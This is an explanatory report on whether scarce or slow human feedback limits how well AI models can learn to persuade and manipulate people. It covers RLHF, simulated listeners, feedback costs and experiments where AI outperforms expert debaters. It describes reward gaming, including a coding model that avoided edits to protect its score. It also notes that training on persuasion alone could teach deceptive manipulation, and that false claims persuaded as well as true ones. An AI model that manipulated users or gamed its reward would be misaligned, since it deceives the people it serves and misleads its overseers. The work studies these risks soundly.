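# Is manipulation skill limited by slow feedback from real people?

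## The question, the opposing claims and the ideas needed to judge them

Large language models are AI systems that learn to write from enormous collections of human text. People now use them for advice, company and help with work, and a conversation with one can change what a person believes, buys or does. Researchers call this persuasion, and much of the worry about it concerns future systems that might do it far better than any human. It is not obvious how such a system would practise. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, but a persuader has to wait for a person to answer, and may wait weeks to learn whether the change of mind lasted. That delay could hold the skill back for a long time, or it could matter very little if a model can learn it from what people have already written, rated and said.

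### Two views of how a persuader could practise

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning well. An attempt to persuade someone takes minutes or hours, so a system can get good at it without planning over months. It can imitate skilled humans. A listener's expressed attitude gives an early sign of whether an approach is working, and advertisers already test two versions of a message against each other and keep the better one. A developer could also pay people to talk to the system. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour.

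She was less sure of the result than of the method, and gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. By "highly competent" she meant roughly that half of the people who talked with the system, forewarned that it might lie, would trust it over their other sources for the next few days. She also saw a weakness in the training signal, because what people say straight after a conversation is a short-term measure and may not be what they really believe.

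In mid-2026 a forum writer under the name NicholasKees took nearly the opposite view. He wrote that current models get almost no practice at dealing with people, and learn about them from text and from scoring systems that developers build out of human preferences. That may be enough to predict what people will do or want, but he didn't think it taught a model how to change what they do. A developer who wanted a persuasive model would have to hire a great many people for it to practise on, or find a cheap substitute such as practice on other AIs. He guessed that good data would be extremely expensive and that no substitute would be especially good, so he leaned towards expecting even very advanced systems to have poor social skills.

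He allowed two exceptions. General intelligence might bring social skill with it, without much practice. Or a system might persuade people without being socially skilled, because it knows more than they do and can produce the relevant facts faster. The second possibility already has some support, since AI systems beat expert human persuaders in a 2026 contest that Clark (2026) called definitive in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

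Barnes and NicholasKees disagree less than they seem to. She described what a determined developer could buy, and he described what models get now, so both can be right. They do disagree about whether the purchase would be worth its price and whether anything cheaper would work.

One reader made a blunter claim in the comments on Mowshowitz (2026), *The Three AI Pills*, arguing that there is no scalable way to measure how persuasive a given response was, and that counting views or shares on social media is no substitute. Developers therefore cannot train models to be more persuasive, the reader argued, and general training does not produce the skill either. The reader was replying to Mowshowitz's blog post, which expresses his expectation that advanced AI will out-persuade any human, if only by combining the skills of many different people with far more speed and information.

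Taken literally, this is wrong, because persuasion can be measured. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and found that further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. When other readers of the blog post pointed to experiments, the commenter cited measurements too, saying that in one set of results the older models GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 persuade people much better than the newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so progress has stalled. Progress may have stalled, but nobody could know that without measuring persuasion.

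The narrower claim that feedback from real people is poorly suited to scoring individual responses is easier to defend. Persuasion is usually measured by the persuasive effect, which is the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people who met the persuader and a control group, usually in percentage points. Researchers use an average because one person's change of mind is weak evidence. People's opinions drift, and some people misread the scale or answer politely. A large experiment can therefore grade a whole model, but training works best with a score for each response. Most of the dispute is about what could supply those scores.

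### How training works, and where human reactions enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes training in two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, and a language model learns to predict how each text continues. These texts include sales pitches, sermons, quarrels and negotiations, often with the replies they drew. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive AI, Jones and Bergen (2024) count such text as one plausible source of manipulation skill. A model could learn argument, rhetoric and emotional language by imitation, along with little-known facts that help to win a point. However, the people in these texts are reacting to each other, not to the model.

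Post-training then shapes the model. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries outputs and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. Engineers call the model's current way of choosing what to say its policy, and RL changes the policy a little at a time. A program can often score mathematics or computer code by checking the answer, so practice is fast and needs no people, but no program can check whether someone has changed their mind.

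Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of getting human judgement into the process. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these records, the preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a person would give. In the usual version the reward model assigns each answer a number *r*, and developers fit those numbers so that

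P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two numbers are equal, the predicted chance is one half, and it approaches one as A's number rises further above B's. Training then uses the reward model to score the policy's attempts, so nobody has to read them.

So human reactions do affect training, but indirectly. The raters have often judged answers from an earlier version of the model. They have also reported which answer they liked, and people can like an answer without being persuaded by it. Liking and persuasion can still overlap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that RLHF may reward models for manipulating users.

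Live feedback is the reactions of real people to what the current version of a model says, gathered while its developers are still improving it. Its usefulness depends on latency, which is how long one round takes, and throughput, which is how many reactions a developer can collect at the same time. Barnes's claim about 30 million chats concerns throughput, while her doubt about what people say straight afterwards is partly about latency. If the aim is influence that lasts a month, a developer can pay more people to talk at once but still has to wait a month to measure the result.

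Jones and Bergen also thought that plentiful feedback could make models rapidly more persuasive. They listed clicks, user sentiment and agreement during a conversation among the signals a developer might use. These signals come from real people and could be live. Jones and Bergen also suggested practice against other language models, citing a finding that models' judgements of what is persuasive correlate fairly well with human ones. Such practice is a substitute for live feedback, so the two should be counted separately in any argument that feedback is plentiful.

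The most ambitious substitute is the simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes probing the simulated listener's beliefs after every turn and using the result as a training score. The resulting persuader also worked on simulated listeners that weren't used in its training. This is the sort of easily obtained proxy NicholasKees doubted, with some reason. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that a language model only instructed to act as the listener does not reproduce how human beliefs change during a dialogue. The same paper offers a more elaborate simulated listener that comes much closer, so the problem may be fixable.

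### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, and so bypasses reasons they could inspect. Jones and Bergen contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, and they treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind.

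*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation in a similar way. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, and that the most effective kinds may leave people unaware of how their judgement was shaped.

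Suppose an adviser wants you to move your savings into a particular fund. She might show you its fees and full record alongside a rival's. Or she might falsely tell you that the offer closes tonight. Most people would call the first rational persuasion and the second manipulation. But if she showed you only the fund's five best years, with every figure correct, people would disagree about which it was. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between the two.

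This is one reason experiments blur the two. A person or model instructed to change somebody's opinion will probably use a mixture of methods, and measuring how far the opinion moved doesn't show which methods moved it. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model for at least five turns or read a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and faced choices about small real commitments. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. They still call the outcome "persuasive efficacy", because both manipulative and non-manipulative cues may have contributed to it. They also counted the manipulative cues separately and found that their frequency did not consistently predict success.

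The evidence is also limited because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in order to measure it. Most of the numbers therefore come from short, low-stakes text chats. They are fairly informative about persuasion, but much less so about manipulation that empties someone's bank account or keeps them in a damaging relationship.

If a developer rewards a model only for changing people's minds, a good argument earns the same reward as a lie the listener never discovers. This could teach the model to manipulate people even if nobody asked for that. Training on approval ratings is less certain to have this effect, because people will rate an answer lower if they notice that it misled them.

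### Predicting people and intervening on them

NicholasKees distinguishes knowing what people will do from knowing how to change it. Statisticians express this difference by writing P(Y | X) for the chance of Y among cases where X happened to occur, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y if you make X happen.

Suppose a shop's staff offer discounts only to customers who are about to walk out. In the shop's records, customers who got a discount bought less often than those who did not. A model trained on these records would predict sales correctly, but it might estimate that discounts put people off, even though offering one to a given customer could well raise the chance of a sale. This problem is common in records of human persuasion, because people choose whom to argue with, what to say and when to give up, and much of what guides those choices is not recorded.

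Passive learning has inherent limits, but *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that a purely passive learner can acquire a general strategy of experimenting to find out what causes what, then using the result to pursue a goal, provided it can intervene once training is over. Explanations in ordinary language helped a great deal, in some cases even where the data alone could not separate one cause from another. Language models trained only to predict the next word also managed it after seeing a few worked examples of experimentation, with explanations, in their prompts.

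Conversation does allow that sort of experiment. A model can ask what worries someone, try a reply, see how the person responds and try something else, all without further training. This weakens the inference from "no practice" to "no skill" but does not remove it, because a person's state of mind is hidden, their answers are noisy, and a wrong move may end the conversation. The model can also test only for effects that appear during the conversation, so it cannot discover in ten minutes which opening remark will have earned someone's trust months later.

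### What would count as a bottleneck

Live feedback is a bottleneck if, without it, a model stops improving or improves much more slowly. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with live feedback and the other with everything except live feedback, keeping computing power, effort and all else equal. They would then measure both copies on real people who played no part in the training. If the second copy kept pace with the first, live feedback would be only one source of skill among several.

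Call the persuasive effect at the start E₀, and the effects after training E(live) and E(without). Then

share kept = (E(without) − E₀) / (E(live) − E₀).

The closer the share is to one rather than zero, the better the substitutes replace live feedback. This assumes that the copy with live feedback improved. If neither copy did, the obstacle is something other than a shortage of feedback, perhaps something in the listeners. Barnes herself raised an evolutionary argument that people should be hard for strangers to manipulate, because those who were easily manipulated would have suffered for it. Such resistance would limit a system however much it practised, and it is easy to mistake for a shortage of feedback.

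The answer may well depend on the skill and the period. The share could be high for ten-minute political chats and low for winning someone's trust over a year, so the test has to specify both.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, in effect ran half of this experiment. They trained a small model on stored data alone and had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Training on stored persuasive arguments made the model more persuasive than its earlier version by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but real gain. A further stage, which used records of which arguments had changed earlier readers' views more, added almost nothing (0.03). So stored data can make a model more persuasive to real people, at least when they read a text and cannot reply. The share cannot be worked out from this study because it had no group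 trained on live feedback.

### The assessor's steps

A risk assessor or forecaster will not usually have the full experiment to go on, and has to put the answer together from parts. A sensible order is:

1. Price live feedback in people, time and money. If it is cheap and quick enough, it limits nobody who is willing to pay.
2. Measure how persuasive models already are before any practice on people, since skill that is already there did not need it.
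3. Look separately at deception and the exploitation of weaknesses, which might not follow the same pattern as fair argument.
4. Ask what approval ratings teach a model about people, given that nearly every chat assistant trains on them.
5. Ask what a model can learn from recorded conversations and behaviour, including whether the records show what caused what.
6. Examine training against simulated people, the substitute that comes closest to unlimited practice.
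7. Check whether gains against simulated people carry over to real ones. A persuader may only have learned the quirks of its practice partner.
8. Consider influence over weeks and outside experiments, where feedback is slowest and the case for a bottleneck ought to be at its best.

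## What live feedback costs in people, time and money

"Slow" live feedback can refer to any of four problems. Each round may take a long time (latency), or too few people may be reacting at once (throughput). One person's reaction may reveal little about what the model did well, so a developer has to collect thousands of them (noise). The outcome that matters may also come months later, such as whether a listener still holds the new opinion (delay). Money easily increases throughput, and it can overcome noise by paying for enough reactions. It does much less for latency and almost nothing for delayed outcomes.

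### The price of a conversation

For their experiments on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which an AI system had tried to change someone's opinion. Their persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes, so that many would take about 8,400 hours of people's time. One person talking day and night would have needed nearly a year, but the researchers finished in 40 days because participants held their conversations in parallel.

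They recruited these listeners through Prolific, an online panel. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers should pay participants at least $12 an hour, and companies pay the panel a fee of about 43% on top. At those rates, 8,400 hours cost roughly $145,000, or $2.57 a conversation. The actual cost would be higher, because people also answer questions before and after they chat. Prolific cites research suggesting that half-hour studies should pay about $16 an hour, since low pay attracts a narrower range of people. At that rate, the dataset would cost about $640,000 if each conversation and its questions took half an hour.

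Either sum is small for a leading AI developer, which spends far more on one large training run. Barnes's 2021 estimate is still close. She estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats, and at the panel's current rates it would buy 35 million.

It would not buy 35 million different listeners, though. The three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. If a developer spread 35 million chats evenly over that many people, each would have more than 800. They would become unusually experienced at being argued with, and a model that had learned to persuade them might do worse, or better, with newcomers. So a developer who wanted tens of millions of chats would probably need a product that people use anyway.

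### Why more people don't make the rounds faster

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model over a hundred rounds of live feedback. Hiring ten times as many listeners makes each round more informative, but the rounds still have to run one after another.

The developer can't collect all the reactions at the start, because they go out of date when the model's behavior changes. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes this problem for a tool that suggests edits while a programmer types. Their training method can estimate the right adjustment only from reactions to the current version of the model, so after each adjustment they have to release the new version and collect reactions again.

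They could do this quickly because the tool handles more than 400 million requests a day and a programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion at once. Each round took one and a half to two hours. In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%.

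The same company later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released an improved version as often as every five hours. Neither system tries to persuade anybody, but both show that a company can repeatedly train a model on live users when their reactions come quickly. Jackson and colleagues noted in their account of the typing tool that most other developers instead train on fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months.

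In a year, a developer could run about 1,750 five-hour rounds, 365 one-day rounds, 52 one-week rounds or six eight-week rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues began collecting conversations on 4 December 2024, and participants first talked to the models improved with those conversations on 7 March 2025, about 13 weeks later. That pace would allow four rounds a year, but they were running a careful experiment and had no reason to hurry. When a chat lasts nine minutes and the rating follows immediately, most of the time in a round goes on recruiting, retraining and checking, which an organisation in a hurry could probably finish in a day or so.

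It's much less clear how many rounds of feedback a persuader needs. Even 13 weeks is no great obstacle if one or two big rounds teach most of what there is to learn. But if the skill builds up over thousands of small corrections, as it does in games, the difference between five hours and eight weeks matters a great deal.

### How many people it takes to see a difference

Noise is where the number of listeners comes in. Suppose two versions of a model differ in their persuasive effect by δ points on a 100-point scale, and individual results have a spread (a standard deviation) of σ points. If n people talk to each version, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. To get both, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n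 gives

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

With a spread of 20 points and a true difference of 2 points, n is about 1,570. With a difference of 0.5 points it is about 25,000, because a difference a quarter of the size needs sixteen times as many people.

The assumed spread of 20 points is slightly pessimistic. Hackenburg and colleagues do not state the spread, but their standard errors and group sizes imply about 14 points once the analysis adjusts for each person's views before the chat. A 14-point spread halves the number of people needed, to about 770 per group for a 2-point difference and 12,300 per group for a half-point difference.

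| One round takes | Rounds in a year | Yearly cost of detecting 2-point differences | Yearly cost of detecting 0.5-point differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 365 | $1.4 million | $23 million |
| A week | 52 | $210,000 | $3.3 million |
| Eight weeks | 6 | $24,000 | $380,000 |

These costs assume a spread of 14 points, two groups per round and $2.57 per conversation, so they cover only the listeners' time in the chat.

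Human persuaders face the same noise, and they can't overcome it by hiring more listeners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that AI won against expert persuaders, in which 43 elite debaters were given a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said instead. After two four-hour sessions, their persuasive effect was 1.0 point higher, which is within the margin of error. Each debater had about 20 earlier conversations to learn from. With a spread of 14 points, the average of 20 results has a margin of error of about six points, so no debater could have told from their own scores whether a new approach was slightly better. A model can pool what it learns from 50,000 conversations, which gives it an advantage over any human who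 practises alone.

The formula overstates what training needs. It estimates what it takes to tell whether a round helped, but a model can improve without anyone being able to tell. If each adjustment is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, many of them add up to an improvement, even though no single one would pass a statistical test. Still, Jackson and colleagues found Composer's live signal so noisy that they needed large batches to see progress, even though their users were reacting to code, where failures are usually fairly obvious.

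### Which sentence did it?

A conversation about politics typically produces one useful number, the change in the listener's opinion. In the contest with experts, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, in replies of nearly 300 words each. This makes it hard to tell what changed the listener's opinion, a difficulty engineers call the credit assignment problem. If the listener ends up eight points more favourable, the cause could be any of those claims, the tone, or the fact that the listener had never thought about the issue before.

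Hackenburg and colleagues took a rather blunt approach, cutting each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and training the reward model to predict the same final outcome from every piece. If a clumsy opening came before a brilliant recovery, the opening got credit too. Such mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of conversations, because conversations that open clumsily more often end badly. The researchers also had the model predict whether the listener had given the latest message a thumbs up. That rating applies to a single message, but it records what the listener found compelling at the time, which might not be what changed their mind.

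Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra factual claim goes with about 0.3 points more persuasion. By the sample-size formula, a developer who wanted to confirm an effect of that size for one particular claim would need about 34,000 conversations that include it and another 34,000 that don't. The developer could vary many claims at once in the same conversations, so testing a hundred claims would not take a hundred times as many. But live practice with a single score at the end seems a slow way to learn the finer points of what to say when. The programmers' typing tool avoids this problem because each suggestion gets its own response.

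### Outcomes that arrive late

Most persuaders want a lasting effect, but most effects fade. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people kept 36% to 42% of the immediate change a month after talking with GPT-4o. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the listeners from the contest with experts after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A developer who trains for lasting influence therefore waits longer and then has to detect a smaller difference. If the gap between two versions shrinks in proportion, it falls from 2 points to about 0.3, and the number of people needed in each group rises from 770 to about 35,000. Some people will also drop out, as in the opinion studies, where only 2,782 of the 4,055 listeners answered the later survey. Slow and covert influence is harder still to practise. The results in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion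 has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) imply that a developer would need about 11,000 people per group, for eight weeks, to tell one hidden persuader from another that is 50% more effective.

The obvious way around this is to train on a quick measure and hope that the later outcome follows. That's reasonable if both measures rank the versions in the same order. They did, at least roughly, in the contest with experts, where the AI was still ahead of the humans months later. It works less well when the aim is to make people do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. A model trained on opinion ratings might therefore get no better at collecting signatures. A developer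 can easily avoid this problem by counting signatures, donations and purchases as they happen. Waiting is necessary only for outcomes that take time to appear, such as lasting trust or a changed habit.

Quick measures are also easy to game. Composer, a coding model, once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer and fewer edits, and corrected the scoring. A persuader trained on ratings given right after a chat could similarly learn to get people to agree out of politeness, and its developers might not find out until they asked the same people again a month later.

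### Consent and its limits

Academic researchers need approval as well as money to practise on people. Three bodies approved the study of 707 issues: an Oxford ethics committee, a board at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and a committee at MIT. Participants read in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model, and were told in a debrief that the study was about political persuasion.

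Review boards allow some deception. In one part of that study, the researchers told a model to use made-up information. Boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the eight-week experiment exempt, although its chatbot hid its goal from participants. The participants did know they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

Feedback from people who know they are in a study is less useful to a model learning to manipulate. Someone who has read a consent form may be more guarded than an unsuspecting target, or less guarded because little is at stake.

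Training is also harder to justify than testing. A committee reviewing a test can read the instructions and judge the likely harm, but nobody can say in advance what a model will try during reinforcement learning. A model trained to exploit loneliness or fear may upset people when it fails and do them real damage when it succeeds. It's hard to imagine a committee approving thousands of rounds of this, so consent probably limits academic research on actual manipulation more than money does.

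The limit is much weaker outside universities. Academic committees don't normally oversee a company that tests a product on its own customers, and criminals don't ask for consent. Cursor's models learned from programmers going about their ordinary work, and a chat company could train its models on anything its product records, such as whether users buy, subscribe or come back the next day. A company might refrain because it has scruples or fears a scandal, but neither slows the feedback.

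### Who the costs would stop

The costs would stop a hobbyist, who is unlikely to have $145,000 for one dataset. They would slow down a university group, which might win a grant for one or two large rounds but not for fifty. Small-time fraudsters couldn't afford a panel either, but they don't need one, because their victims react for free and a payment is a quick, unmistakable sign that the manipulation worked. However, they have too few conversations to learn from and lack the skill to turn a few hundred into a better model.

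A political campaign or a medium-sized company could manage more. Weekly rounds that detect 2-point differences cost about $210,000 a year in listeners' time, plus engineers and computing. Governments can afford that. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's work, Gausen (2025) places controlled trials with real people among the more expensive ways to measure AI influence, but her team had still studied nearly 100,000 participants, including 3,500 who used AI systems for a month.

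Leading AI developers could pay for everything in the table above, and those with popular chatbots wouldn't need to hire listeners. Ten-minute conversations are quick and affordable enough for these developers to give their models plenty of practice at changing minds. A forecaster should therefore treat any shortage of live feedback from short chats with an immediate measure of success as a choice that a rich developer could reverse within months. But if each version is judged by what people believe ten months later, even the richest developer could complete only about one round a year.

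## How persuasive models are before any practice on people

Even developers who can afford live feedback may not need it to make a model persuasive. Ordinary chat models already change people's minds when simply told to, and researchers have measured how well they do it in several large experiments. Most of the models tested had no training aimed at persuasion, or none that their developers have disclosed. But they had learned from people's ratings of their answers, so "before any practice" here means before any practice at persuading.

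### From a draw to a clear lead

Early comparisons found models and human persuaders roughly equal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. It reported results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small. The models were ahead by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This average combines quite different results, because the studies varied by much more than chance would explain.

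Those results are old for this field. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons also used a single fixed message that the reader couldn't reply to, and five of those messages were under 200 words.

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments comparing the persuasiveness of AI and expert humans, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders were ordinary models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to concentrate on information. A control group chatted with an AI about something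 unrelated to politics.

To give the humans a good chance, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost to the models, as did every other group of people.

| Persuaders | Practice beforehand | Persuasive effect (points) |
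|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations over a career (median) | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Years of competition and about 5 practice chats | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 25 chats and a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | No known persuasion training | About 9.7 |
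| AI without limits | No known persuasion training | About 13 |

The AI beat the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points when the researchers pooled the experiments, and by 6.0 points when they compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. Each lead is more than half of what the debaters achieved.

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's lead therefore covers actions as well as opinions, although a £1 bonus is easy to give away and the same ratio may not hold for large sums.

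### What practice did for the humans

The contest is also a rough test of how much practice on live people helps, because the human groups had very different amounts of it. The canvassers had far more than anyone else, but on policy issues they were only 2.2 points more persuasive than online workers with no preparation, and slightly less persuasive than the amateurs from the tournament. At raising money, which is the canvassers' profession, the AI had more than three times their effect.

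This comparison is unfair to the canvassers because they usually work face to face. In a typed chat, they could not use their voice or expression, or benefit from the awkwardness people feel about refusing someone in person. Some of what they had learned in 10,000 conversations was probably useless.

The debaters were coached in the same medium in which they were tested. Their small gain from coaching may have been due to chance, but they did change how they argued. They wrote 19% more words per message and made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of 707 issues estimated that each claim was worth 0.3 points, so the extra claims would be worth about half a point. The debaters seem to have understood what the AI was doing and copied it as much as their typing allowed.

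Individual human persuaders also differed little from one another. The highest of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's effect. Within a group, the real differences in ability had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. The champions and their peers had less than twice the effect of people who had not prepared.

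The humans had very little feedback, so their results don't show that feedback is worthless. The debaters did not learn from their practice chats how far they had moved the listener, and the tournament players learned only whether they had reached the next round. The coaching tool was the first proper feedback any of them received. Models can gain more from feedback than the debaters did. In the 2025 study, a reward model fitted to recorded conversations made open models 2.3 points more persuasive.

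So the practice people normally get adds a few points at most in short typed arguments, and a model can beat very practised people without it. The human results can't show how much a model would gain from better practice.

### Winning by volume

Typing speed mattered a great deal. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (give or take 1.7), while the unrestricted AI stayed 4.1 points ahead of them.

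The researchers think the AI is more persuasive because it can fit more facts into a conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Listeners rated the restricted AI nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well they felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

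This would also explain the earlier tie between AI and people. A study that limits both sides to one short message takes away the AI's main advantage, and without it the AI is about as persuasive as a person.

Hackenburg and colleagues had already found evidence in their 2025 study that information makes models more persuasive. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60. Some methods that seem to need more social skill did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and exchanges personal experiences. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive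 effect.

The human results from the contest suggest that stories, values and listening are weak methods in a short typed chat whoever uses them, so the models' results with these methods may not be due to poor listening. Human persuaders reported relying more on these methods than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

It is still unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might just look like a strong case. Making 37 claims might also raise the chance of including the one that matters to a particular reader. If so, a model that has never practised on people can make up for not knowing the reader by making many claims, as long as the reader keeps reading.

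Some evidence suggests that an AI's persuasiveness doesn't depend heavily on how much it writes. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI tried to talk 2,193 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers removed one feature of the AI's approach at a time. Its effect shrank substantially when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The effect held up when they told it to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies, and when they told it to inform people rather than persuade them.

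However, the groups in that experiment were only large enough to reliably detect a halving of the effect. In the contest, the AI lost about 30% of its effect when the researchers cut its replies by four-fifths and slowed it down. Costello and colleagues could easily have missed a loss of that size. The two results are consistent if a persuader needs some good evidence and each further claim adds less than the one before.

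The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made about five claims per conversation, judging by the size of their increase, while the restricted AI made 12. If each claim had been equally persuasive, the debaters should have finished about three points behind, but they matched the AI. Their claims were therefore more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or dealt with the listener more skilfully. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, with the restricted AI included, the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence that humans have a skill that the AI lacks and makes up for by making more claims.

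Because the models make so many claims, these results are also closer to manipulation than "an exchange of facts" suggests. In the 2025 study, fact-checkers and an AI with web search rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts and 78% under other instructions. In the contest, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. A careless persuader can therefore be as successful as an honest one, and someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has little chance to check any of them.

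### What size and general training add

Models should need little practice on people to gain an advantage in delivering facts, because they learn the facts in pretraining and get their speed from the computers they run on. If this is right, persuasiveness should rise as models get larger, even if nobody trains them to persuade.

It does, though slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive effect rises by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining:

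gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power).

Their cleanest evidence comes from open models that they trained themselves. The models all learned to hold a conversation from the same 100,000 examples of non-persuasive dialogue, so they differed only in size and pretraining. Persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The largest model was trained with about 5,000 times the computing power of the smallest, which implies a difference of nearly 7 points. Some of that difference may arise only because the smallest models struggle to hold a conversation at all. But even Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, had an effect of about 6 points, although nobody had scored its training conversations by how persuasive they were.

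The pattern does not clearly hold among models that companies had finished training in their own ways. For these models, the estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and the true figure could well be zero or negative. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. By the formula, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain that much from size alone.

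This gap makes it hard to establish a clean baseline. OpenAI made the later version much more persuasive by changing its general training, probably without meaning to, and hasn't published what it changed. It might have taught the model to write longer and more detailed answers. It might also have used more human ratings, in which case human feedback contributed to the skill. The later version's claims were also accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points.

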